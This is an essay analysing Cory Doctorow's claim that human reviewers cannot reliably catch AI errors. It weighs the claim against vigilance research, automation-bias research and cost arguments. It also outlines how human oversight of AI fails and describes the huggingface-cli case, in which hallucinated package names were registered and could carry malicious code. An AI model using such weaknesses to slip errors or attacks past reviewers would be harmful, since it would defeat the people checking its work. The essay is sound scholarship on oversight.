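# Cory Doctorow's "automation blindness" argument against relying on a human in the loop

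## Doctorow's argument and how it developed

Cory Doctorow is a science-fiction novelist, journalist and activist who has worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, for nearly 25 years. He coined the word "enshittification" for the way online platforms decay. Since 2022 he has argued, mostly in his newsletter Pluralistic, that having a person check an AI's output is a poor safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

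A "human in the loop" is someone whose job is to review an automated system's decisions and override the wrong ones. Vendors and governments offer this arrangement as an answer to almost any worry about letting an imperfect system make important decisions. Doctorow thinks it mostly doesn't work. He argues that people can't stay alert for the rare errors of a system that is usually right, a failing he calls "automation blindness". As a result, he says, the reviewer is there mainly to take the blame.

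He also uses two terms that he credits to automation theory. A centaur is a person who gets help from a machine and stays in charge of it, as a driver does with a car. A reverse centaur is a person who has to assist a machine at the machine's pace. His usual example is the Amazon warehouse picker, who stands in one place while robotic shelves roll up and a buzzing bracelet directs each grab.

### From an aside to a book

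Doctorow first made the argument as an aside in *Undetectable, undefendable back-doors for machine learning*, an October 2022 Pluralistic post about ways to sabotage machine-learning systems. He wrote that it is "neurologically impossible" for a person to stay watchful when the machine's errors are rare but disastrous, and offered one link in support.

Ten months later, Doctorow found an example on Microsoft's travel site. Its guide to Ottawa recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and advised them to go "on an empty stomach". Other guides on the site explained to visitors to Montreal what a hamburger is, and told people looking for photogenic spots in Tokyo to eat Wagyu beef. Microsoft blamed "human error" and denied that this was "unsupervised AI". In *Supervised AI isn't*, posted on Pluralistic on 23 August 2023, Doctorow read the denial as an admission that an AI had written the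 guide and a person had approved it. He argued more generally that if a machine is nearly always right, the job of reviewing every decision and pressing a green button when it is correct turns into the job of pressing the green button. He attributed this to how brains allocate neurons to practised tasks, and used airport screeners as an example.

The travel guide is an odd example of automation blindness. Anyone who read the page with ordinary care would have noticed a food bank on a list of tourist attractions. More likely, nobody had time to read it. Doctorow partly suggests this himself when he reports that Microsoft had spent three years cutting its writing staff and describes the remaining reviewers as racing the clock.

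In "What Kind of Bubble is AI?", his December 2023 column for the science-fiction trade magazine *Locus*, Doctorow explained why human reviewers would always be short of time. He asked whether paying customers could ever cover the cost of running large AI models. He argued that the valuable uses are mostly high-stakes ones that need careful human review, which cancels out the savings. His evidence was Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that by his account replaced each driver with 1.5 better-paid remote supervisors. Cruise is a single company, and it had just had to take its cars off San Francisco's streets, so the example shows that supervision can cost more than the work it replaces, but not that it usually does.

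Doctorow combined these ideas in two Pluralistic posts in April 2024. *Humans are not perfectly vigilant*, published on 1 April, brought in centaurs and reverse centaurs and ended by calling the human in the loop "the crumple-zone for a robot". The phrase alludes to Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Three weeks later, in *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*, Doctorow argued that because a language model produces statistically likely continuations, its mistakes are the most probable ways of being wrong, and the most common ones are "perfectly camouflaged as the truth". A human beginner's mistakes tend to be erratic, which makes them easier for a reviewer to spot.

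By the autumn he had turned to governments. Pluralistic's *AI's "human in the loop" isn't*, of 30 October 2024, draws on a review of oversight policies by Ben Green, a mathematician and public policy expert. Doctorow then asks whether shifting the blame is the point, a question his earlier posts had only touched on. He asserted as much in May 2025 in Pluralistic's *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers*, which describes programmers whose employer had raised their quotas until they could meet them only by letting an AI write most of the code. The person reviewing that code, he wrote, is there less to catch the AI's errors than "to catch the blame".

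In his second Locus column on the subject, in September 2025, Doctorow tried to explain why some people love working with AI and others find it a misery. He presented the column to newsletter readers in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*. In December he condensed his argument into a speech at the University of Washington, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. The book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, followed in June 2026. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, Doctorow says he developed it in public, through essays and the speeches that pulled them together. By then his emphasis had moved well away from neurons. *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (2026), a sympathetic review by Pennisi, quotes the book's advice "to switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses".

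### The argument in five steps

Doctorow never sets the argument out as a numbered proof, but the texts add up to one:

1. People cannot stay alert for errors that are rare.
2. An AI's errors look like its correct output.
3. The buyer of an AI saves money only if a few people review a great deal of output, fast.
4. So the check fails.
5. So the reviewer's real function is to take the blame.

Step 1 comes from the October 2022 aside that Doctorow expanded in *Supervised AI isn't*. Step 2 comes from the April 2024 posts. Step 3 comes from the December 2023 column, though he had already written in October 2022 that there is no market for an automated loan officer that only gives recommendations for a person to evaluate. In the April 2024 posts, he also draws step 4 from all three premises. He hinted at step 5 in April 2024, raised it as a "what if" that October, and has stated it outright since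 May 2025.

The first three steps are separate claims, and any one can be false while the others hold. If errors are common, step 1 does not apply. If they are glaring, step 2 is false. If checking is quick and easy, a few people can review a great deal. Each step that holds makes the human check worse, and together they make it much worse. But a check can fail to different degrees, and a reviewer who catches half the errors is still worth having, even though the system remains unsafe. Doctorow calls human oversight "a fantasy" and automation blindness "inescapable", which fits a reviewer who catches almost nothing. Reasoning about incentives cannot establish whether reviewers do that badly; that requires evidence on detection rates.

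Step 1 also requires the AI to be good, because a reviewer loses the habit of looking for errors only if the machine is right nearly every time. This is in tension with Doctorow's repeated claim that AI can't do your job, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler calls the reverse centaur idea "phenomenal" but holds that people with Doctorow's outlook are wrong about what AI can do and where it is heading. These two views are consistent. If anything, a more capable AI strengthens step 1 by making errors rarer, though it also leaves fewer errors to do harm.

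The first four steps do not establish step 5. An employer might install a reviewer in good faith and wrongly believe the reviewer is catching mistakes. To conclude that the reviewer's real function is to take the blame, Doctorow also needs a claim about what employers want or what their incentives reward. In the May 2025 post, he openly makes the argument depend on the purpose of automation. If the purpose is better goods at lower prices, reviewers who miss bugs are a serious problem for the employer. If it is to discipline workers into accepting worse pay and conditions, whatever happens to quality, the arrangement suits the employer well.

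His evidence for the second purpose is mostly history and inference. In the May post, he compares technology companies to the mill owners whom the Luddites fought. In a Pluralistic post of August 2025, he argues that technology bosses had always resented their scarce and confident programmers, and points out that they fired them en masse and cancelled the staff "town halls" as soon as the supply of labour caught up with demand. Ordinary cost-cutting could also explain mass layoffs after a hiring boom. He also describes the same bosses differently in Pluralistic's *Model collapse* (2026), where the employer who replaces staff with AI is a "credulous dolt" whose wish for pliable workers made him easy for a salesman to fool. An employer fooled in this way thinks the AI works, and presumably thinks the checking works too, so he hasn't hired a reviewer to be a scapegoat.

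A weaker reading of step 5 is that the person who signed gets the blame, whatever the employer intended. That reading needs facts about how courts, employers and the public assign responsibility, which steps 1 to 4 don't supply either.

### What the radiology example shows about cost

Doctorow's favourite illustration of step 3 is a hospital buying software that reads X-rays. In the speech he describes a purchase he would welcome. Radiologists who now read about 100 X-rays a day would get an instant second opinion from the AI, and would look again whenever it flagged a tumour they might have missed. The hospital would pay for the software and each radiologist might read only 98 X-rays a day, but the hospital would find more cancers. He had made the same point in the first Locus column, where he wrote that AI "should make radiology more expensive, in order to make it more accurate".

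Doctorow says nobody is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in that. He expects hospitals to be pitched a plan to dismiss nine in every ten radiologists and have the tenth sign off the AI's diagnoses at speed. When the AI misses a tumour, that radiologist will have signed the diagnosis.

He gave the most detailed figures in June 2026, to Democracy Now!, in *How to Think About AI*. Ten radiologists cost a hospital $3 million a year and read a hundred X-rays a day each. Under the first plan the hospital adds software at $1 million a year and its bill rises by a third. Under the second it saves $2.7 million in salaries and shares that with the vendor; if they split it evenly, the hospital's total bill falls to $1.65 million. The surviving radiologist, assuming the same number of patients, now answers for a thousand X-rays a day. In an eight-hour shift that leaves about 29 seconds for each,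 where there used to be nearly five minutes. (Doctorow talks of "clicking OK a hundred times a minute", which his own numbers don't support. A tenfold cut is bad enough.)

Doctorow's example skips the cases in between. By his numbers, if the software costs $1 million, the hospital loses money by dismissing three radiologists and has to dismiss four before it saves any. The remaining six then have about three minutes per X-ray. That still puts pressure on them to work fast, but far less than if nine of the ten were dismissed, and cheaper software would reduce it further. Whether three minutes is enough depends on how long a proper check takes after the AI has done a first reading. Doctorow assumes it takes as long as reading the X-ray from scratch. If he is right, step 3 follows almost by definition, but if a proper check takes half that time, a hospital could save money and still check properly.

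The dismissals are also hypothetical. Doctorow told Democracy Now! that he was not predicting this outcome for radiologists, who are scarce and, some have told him, can dictate how their hospitals adopt the tools.

### The uses he accepts

Doctorow isn't against using AI, and the uses he approves of help show the limits of his argument. For example, his car sounds an alert if he signals a turn while another vehicle is in his blind spot. He usually remembers to check the blind spot himself, and the alert is there for the times he forgets. The version of AI radiology he approves of works the same way. In both cases, the machine does the constant monitoring that people are bad at, so automation blindness doesn't arise.

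In the Internet Archive's microfiche project, by contrast, an AI proposes page labels and a human operator checks them. The Archive, a non-profit digital library, is scanning a large collection of journals and needs to mark where each issue begins and ends and find its index pages. Doctorow reports that work which might have taken years is going very fast. The operator reviews a great deal of output quickly, and so fits the definition of a human in the loop given in the same October 2024 post, but Doctorow does not object to this arrangement. The stakes are low, and a glance is enough to tell whether a page is the first page of a journal.

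Doctorow once wanted to quote something from a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he ran about 30 hours of recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-transcription model, on his laptop. He searched the transcripts for the remark, then played the audio at that point to confirm the wording. He had to check only one sentence against the original, and any errors elsewhere didn't matter. The doctors in a Pluralistic post of October 2024 have to use the same kind of technology for patients' records, but they are supposed to find whatever the software has invented. Those mistakes could be anywhere, and the doctors have to look for them while dealing with the load of paperwork that is the reason they were given the AI.

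### The programmer who chooses AI

*Supervised AI isn't* calls the limit on vigilance an "inescapable, biological aspect of human cognition". If so, it should affect everyone, including senior programmers who choose to use AI and are delighted with it. Doctorow knows such programmers and believes them. In the May 2026 post, he says when workers control how they use a tool, "we should defer to their own experience".

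He explains that coders who love AI are doing a different job. Almost all of them, he said in the speech, are experienced people who decide for themselves what to hand over, such as style sheets that must make a web page look right in several browsers. These are fiddly to write but easy to check by opening the page in each browser. They may also use AI to convert a single data file when they don't want to write a whole program for it. They work at their own pace and drop the AI when it stops being useful. In Pluralistic's *The difference between "today's task" and "accretive work"* (July 2026), he also distinguished software people write for themselves, where "it works" may be good enough, from production code that others have to rely on and maintain.

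For the tasks he lists, this is a good answer. An error in a style sheet shows up on the screen, so step 2 doesn't apply, and without a quota neither does step 3. But this is because of the task and the pace, not because the programmer chose to use AI. A junior employee whose boss assigned the same style sheets, with the same time to look at them, would be just as safe. And a senior programmer who freely lets an AI write thousands of lines of production code, then reads them through looking for a rare flaw, has the attention problem that step 1 describes. Doctorow concedes that centaurs "may make poor choices", and says only that the choices are theirs. Having that choice affects how people feel about their work, but not how many bugs they miss.

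Deferring to users' experience doesn't help much either. People with automation blindness don't know they are missing errors, so they could report being as satisfied as users who aren't missing any, at least until something breaks. Willison (2026) quotes a scene from the programmer Florian Herrengt in which a team is on its fourth attempt to have an AI fix the same bug, and the person who worked on the feature no longer knows where its data comes from. The scene is a vignette rather than a study, but it could happen without a tyrannical boss.

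Control does matter when a worker notices errors but can't reject them. The July 2026 post also quotes a programmer in aviation who thinks aircraft are now unsafe "thanks to the code I had to sign off on". The programmer saw that the code was bad but had to approve it. This was a failure of authority rather than automation blindness, and a worker with the power to refuse would have avoided it. Doctorow's two terms blur this distinction, since being a centaur depends on who is in charge and automation blindness depends on what the person has to watch for. When Democracy Now! asked him whether an AI could scan first and a radiologist review its findings, he accepted the idea provided the radiologist decides how the scanning is done. A radiologist with that power could insist on fewer scans and more time for each, or refuse the arrangement. But one who agrees to it still has to find the rare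 tumour that the AI missed.

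## Why people miss rare events

In his August 2023 Pluralistic post, Doctorow wrote that reviewers miss rare errors, and that people who work on automation have long known this and call it "automation blindness" or "automation inattention". He gave a single PubMed link as support.

Researchers usually write about "automation-induced complacency" or the "out-of-the-loop performance problem" rather than "automation blindness". Both terms appear in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 paper on people supervising automated systems. The closest term in wording is "inattentional blindness", which means failing to see something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues studied it by staging runway incursions for 60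 non-pilots in a flight simulator. This isn't quite the same problem as reviewing AI output, because the reviewer knows to look for errors.

Doctorow's phrase "automation blindness" combines three effects that psychologists study separately. People watching for something get worse at it over time. Even when they are fresh, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They also check a machine less when it usually works. All three effects are real, but they have different causes and remedies.

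### Getting worse with time

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a blank background for two hours and had to report each double jump. In Mackworth's 1948 results, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. After that they got only slightly worse, missing 28% in the last half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

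After two hours of extremely dull work, the observers were still catching more than seven signals in ten. Missing the others is a serious failure if the signals are submarines, but it is far from missing almost all of them.

Other tasks produce a faster decline. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends one in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays up for 1,120 milliseconds instead of the usual 800. Detection starts falling within three minutes. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) reports that even highly trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within ten minutes.

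How much detection falls during a watch depends on how visible the targets are. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) cites an experiment in which detection of high-contrast targets fell from 97% to 93% after ten minutes of watching, while detection of low-contrast targets fell from 95% to 83%. This supports Doctorow's argument, because its second step is that an AI's errors are hard to see.

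Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues also ran an experiment that separated rarity from tiredness. Participants watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of the screen, and pressed a button if a dot failed to turn away in time. They did this for about half an hour with 50% of the relevant dots failing to turn, and for about half an hour with 6%. When failures were common, participants improved at first, then levelled off at about 17% missed. When failures were rare, misses rose from 40% in the first block to as much as 76% in the last. Each block had only two of the rare targets, so the 76% is approximate, but the trend over the whole session is clear.

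Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare events. According to resource theory, paying attention uses up a mental resource that takes time to recover. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, call this the dominant account and note in its favour that people find simple monitoring tasks surprisingly hard. Mindlessness theory attributes the misses to monotony, which makes responses automatic and lets the mind wander. Resource-control theory tries to reconcile the two by proposing that the control keeping attention on the task weakens over time, so attention drifts to daydreams. According to opportunity-cost theories, people keep weighing the dull task against whatever else they could be thinking about and gradually come to favour the alternatives, without any mental resource running down.

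This dispute bears on Doctorow's word "inescapable". Greater motivation might help if people miss things because their minds wander, but not if a mental resource has run out. In *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial introducing a collection of new studies, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) point to two in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline in vigilance but did not eliminate it. They read this as evidence against simple depletion, though they think no single theory explains everything.

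It's also unclear how much of this applies to someone reviewing AI output. The double jump in Mackworth's test was over in a moment, whereas a reviewer can reread a paragraph and must decide on every item. That should help, unless the reviewer has a quota to meet. Gartenberg and colleagues gave students a 40-minute monitoring task in two versions, one of which required them to hold the target in memory. Performance fell more steeply in one version than the other only when the researchers counted late answers as misses. Eye tracking showed growing delays in both. A tiring reviewer with no deadline might take longer, while one with a deadline would start missing things.

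### Missing more because there is less to find

Even a reviewer who took frequent breaks would face the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where people looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

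The effect also occurs in radiology. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into the ordinary workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them. Radiologists who read the same cases in a test where half showed cancer missed 12%.

Signal detection theory explains how people can miss rare events even when their eyesight and concentration are steady. Each item gives the observer some evidence that it is a target. Targets give more evidence on average than other items, but the two groups overlap, so the observer has to choose a cut-off, called the criterion, and report everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well the observer can tell targets from other items,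 wherever the cut-off is.

If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and a share p of the items are targets, the cut-off that gives the fewest total errors is

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

standard deviations above the average non-target. As an illustration, take an observer with a d′ of 2.5. When half the items are targets, the best cut-off is 1.25, and the observer catches 89% of targets while raising a false alarm on 11% of the other items. When 1% are targets, the best cut-off rises to about 3.09, and the observer catches only 28%. The ability to tell targets apart hasn't changed. The observer now demands more evidence before reporting anything, because almost every item is harmless and a lenient cut-off would produce a flood of false alarms.

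The table shows what the same observer would do with 10,000 items, 100 of them targets, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

| How bad a miss is | Targets caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as a false alarm | 28 | 10 |
| 10 times as bad | 63 | 150 |
| 99 times as bad | 89 | 1,046 |

Real observers don't seem to shift as far as this ideal one, since Wolfe's participants still found 70% of the rare tools. But the illustration shows that a high miss rate doesn't necessarily mean people have stopped paying attention.

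The vigilance decrement might also be partly due to a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that false alarms rise if people's sensitivity is failing and fall if people are just demanding more evidence. But people make so few false alarms in the classic tasks that a fall is hard to detect. Hemmerich and colleagues describe newer studies that fit a curve to people's responses. One found stricter criteria, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention over time, but later ones confirmed only the stricter criteria and the lapses.

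People miss some rare targets because, after a long run of pressing "no", they press it again before they have finished looking. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and his colleagues later found that many of the misses remained when the images were harder. Still, Doctorow's reviewer, who presses a green button all day, would probably benefit from a way to undo it.

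### Trusting a machine that usually works

In the experiments described so far, no machine had done the job first. When a machine has, people may also show automation complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines as monitoring an automated system less than one should, which leads to failures.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people catch faults that an automated system misses. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to catch any engine faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant system caught about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those with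 the variable system. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, people caught nearly all of the faults under either system.

These faults weren't rare. Even at its more reliable setting, the system missed about one in eight. People stopped checking because the system behaved consistently and they had other things to do. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, also ties complacency to competing tasks. It reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

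So complacency fits some of Doctorow's examples better than others. A doctor who has to check an AI's transcripts as well as see patients is in much the same position as those volunteers. Someone whose whole job is to approve an AI's output isn't, but is still subject to the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect.

Doctorow also assumes that people get worse at checking a machine as it gets more reliable. The evidence is mixed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies linking complacency to highly reliable systems, and one in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people doing the job by hand. But in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), where participants monitored three automated displays at once, detection stayed mostly the same across levels of reliability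 and got worse when the workload was high. Participants were also about 2.5 times as likely to overlook something the automation had missed as to overlook one of its false alarms. The radiologist would probably likewise find it easier to reject a tumour the AI has wrongly flagged than to notice one it has missed.

Much of this research comes from aviation, where systems can be extremely reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators overtrusting systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Language models are far less reliable, and their users are often untrained. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in narrow domains, and leaves open whether generative AI makes these effects stronger, weaker or different.

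Doctorow also says people click "OK" on browser warnings about bad security certificates because 99.99% of the time the cause is a certificate that someone forgot to renew. This example doesn't belong under this heading, since the browser has already found the possible danger and displayed it. People ignore the warning because it is nearly always a false alarm, and the remedy is reducing false alarms rather than making users more alert.

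### The airport screeners

Doctorow's main example is the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. He says its screeners are superb at spotting water bottles because they see them all day, but terrible at spotting the guns and bombs that undercover testers carry.

Airport screeners have done terribly in published tests. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts. Two years later it reported a failure rate of around 80%.

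It's much less clear that automation blindness caused the failures. In one of the 2015 tests, the tester set off an alarm, and the officer who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. That officer didn't need to stay alert for a rare event, because the alarm had already signaled one. In the 2017 tests, the department's inspector general found problems with equipment and procedures as well as with the screeners' performance. Testers also know how checkpoints work and can hide things accordingly. The detailed results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the failures involved a screener missing something on an X-ray.

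Screeners also find many guns, with the TSA reporting 6,737 at checkpoints in 2023, about eight per million passengers. Doctorow discounts these because nearly all belong to travellers who forgot they were carrying one. But a forgotten gun looks the same on an X-ray as a smuggled one in the same position, so finding it takes the same skill. With targets that rare, the observer in the illustration, trying only to minimise total errors, would catch about three in every 10,000 guns. Actual screeners must either see guns far more clearly than that observer or treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm. Nobody knows how many guns they miss, so the 6,737 finds don't give a detection rate.

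Rarity probably causes some of the misses in airport screening. In 2013 Wolfe and his colleagues found that newly trained TSA screeners, too, missed more targets when targets were rare. The airport example is still weak evidence for how large the effect is outside the laboratory.

Doctorow's explanation, that the brain reassigns neurons from tasks we have stopped practising, is weaker still. Something like this might explain deskilling, the slow loss of an unpractised skill, or a screener's failure to recognise a bomb part seen only in training. It can't explain why Mackworth's observers got worse within an hour at a task they were doing continuously. Attention also recovers quickly after a brief break, which Sharpe and Tyndall mention as a difficulty for resource theory. This is a difficulty for Doctorow's explanation too, because a brain that had reassigned the relevant neurons would need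 retraining.

### What helps, and what it costs

Breaks are the obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement. In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011), Ariga and Lleras found that people who twice switched briefly to another task during a long monitoring session showed no decline in performance, while those who did not switch got worse. This was one modest laboratory study, and breaks do not make targets any less rare.

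Airports use threat image projection to help screeners notice rare weapons. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they caught them. This makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Its effect on the detection of real weapons is hard to measure, because nobody counts the ones that get through, but laboratory research supports the principle. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. This helped them keep a more suitable threshold for deciding that a target was present when targets were rare and feedback was poor. An employer could similarly plant known errors in an AI's output and measure what share of them the reviewers catch.

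Changing the consequences of misses and false alarms shifts the criterion directly, and Skinner and Giesbrecht note that researchers already use instructions and rewards to do this. In the illustration, someone who treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm catches 89 targets instead of 28, but also raises about a thousand more false alarms that somebody has to look into. A quota discourages flagging, because every false alarm takes up the reviewer's time, while a missed error has no consequences for the reviewer until someone traces it back.

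Complacency is harder to treat, since practice alone doesn't remove it. One approach is adaptive automation, which changes how much the machine does based on the operator's workload and attention. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted the recommendations in influential studies of human supervision. Around 70% or more of the studies recommended designing for the supervisor's mental processes or making better use of the surrounding situation, and about half recommended reducing the amount of supervision or using training, selection and incentives. Fewer than about 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether. These figures don't show whether the advice works, but few of the researchers seem to think human supervision is hopeless.

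Sharpe and Tyndall's argument is the closest to Doctorow's. They argue that nobody can be perfectly vigilant, partly because brain rhythms make attention rise and fall several times a second. Intensive training has helped elite soldiers stay vigilant for longer, and the drug modafinil reduces the decline in vigilance, but neither eliminates lapses. Sharpe and Tyndall would rather have machines do the routine monitoring and people interpret what the machines find, which is how Doctorow's blind-spot alert works.

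Doctorow is right that misses are "inescapable" if he means that every reviewer will sometimes miss things. But his argument holds only if reviewers miss so much that the check is hardly worth having, and the psychology doesn't show that human brains make this unavoidable. People missed 7% of the tools in one arrangement and 30% in another. They caught a third of an automated system's failures when they were busy and nearly all of them when they weren't. Employers control many of the conditions that make the difference, including the pace, breaks, other duties and the penalty for raising a false alarm. Most improvements take up reviewers' time, so Doctorow's case depends more on his claim about what employers will pay for than on his claim about the brain.

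## How well people catch AI errors

The vigilance experiments mostly used clocks, gauges and pictures of luggage, while the reviewers Doctorow describes read diagnoses, computer code and police alerts. Researchers have since studied people doing much the same work as those reviewers. Their results bear on whether an AI's errors are hard to see, whether human review saves money only when it is rushed, and how badly that review fails.

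### Errors that look right

A language model tends to produce likely continuations, which are usually true when the facts follow a regular pattern. When there is an exception, the model may follow the pattern anyway, and its output looks the same as it would if the exception didn't exist.

In the second of his April 2024 Pluralistic posts, Doctorow gives the example of "huggingface-cli". Programmers use libraries, which are ready-made packages of code that they fetch by name. AI models kept writing code that called one library "huggingface-cli", as the usual naming convention would suggest, but its real name was slightly different. A security researcher published a harmless package under the invented name, and numerous companies built it into their software. An attacker could have done the same with a harmful package.

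The example is good because the name is correctly spelled and fits the convention. A person reading that code would notice the error only if they knew the real name or looked it up.

Doctorow goes too far in his 2025 speech, published on Pluralistic, when he calls such bugs "literally statistically indistinguishable from working code". They look like working code, but a program that calls a missing library fails as soon as someone runs it. In 2024 a chatbot typically left it to a person to run its code. Current models run their code, read the error messages and test the result before handing it over. Those tests would have caught "huggingface-cli" until someone registered the name. After that, the installation would have succeeded, and only checking who had published the package would have exposed the problem. Testing also removes the errors that are easiest to find, so those left for a human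 reviewer are harder to find on average, which supports Doctorow's argument.

The number of camouflaged errors also depends on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. One that guesses on 60% of the rest gives 120 wrong answers per thousand questions, and one that guesses on 5% gives 10. Those 10 may be just as well camouflaged, but a buyer who cares about errors can choose the model that makes fewer.

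### Following bad advice

Reviewers sometimes show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice over one's own judgment or other evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half got the recommendations unaltered. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other half. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

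Participants with the sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. Those with the sound advice put the right diagnosis at the top of the list in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed advice. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

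The trial supports Doctorow's view that expertise and warnings are not enough, but not the idea that reviewers catch almost nothing, since the group given flawed advice still got about three in four diagnoses right. Every group worked with AI and had the training, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, or whether the training helped.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

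Another experiment in the same review is the closest to Doctorow's example of a radiologist who has to find the tumour that the AI missed. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader caught 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The experiment was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so 39% is not an estimate for an ordinary clinic. But the drop is large and in the direction Doctorow would predict.

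None of these experiments tests automation blindness in the strict sense, because the errors were common. Planted mistakes affected half of the Pakistani cases and 30% of the graded mammograms. Errors would be rarer in real use, and the low-prevalence effect should make people miss a larger share of them. But no patient was at risk in the experiments, and real consequences might make people more careful.

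As an example of automation bias, Doctorow wrote in his October 2024 Pluralistic post that London police officers had judged facial recognition to be "300% better than its actual performance". The figure goes back to Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). They observed six occasions on which police cameras compared passers-by with a watch list. Officers reviewed 42 of the resulting matches, rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough to act on. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that 14 were the wrong person and 8 the right one.

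Officers accepted 62% of the matches, about three times the 19% that proved correct. They would have accepted a little over twice as many as were correct if the four people who got away were all correct matches. An officer who stops someone to check their identity also hasn't necessarily concluded that the match is right.

If the 16 matches these officers rejected were all wrong, they caught about half of the false ones. The system was wrong most of the time, so they had no long run of correct answers to make them complacent. They still believed it too readily, and police stopped 14 people by mistake as a result.

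### Losing the skill to check

In the same October 2024 post, Doctorow argued that experts who supervise a machine get out of practice because they no longer do the work that leads to a conclusion. His book draws on a much-reported study of this, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

Four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

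The study did not measure whether doctors missed the software's errors, because the software was off, but the book treats it as evidence of automation blindness. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgment at the bedside, from what they call skill reallocation, in which people gradually practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They recommend regularly working with the AI off to preserve unaided skills. Deskilling would matter indirectly to Doctorow's argument, since a doctor who has become worse at finding growths is presumably worse at noticing those the software misses.

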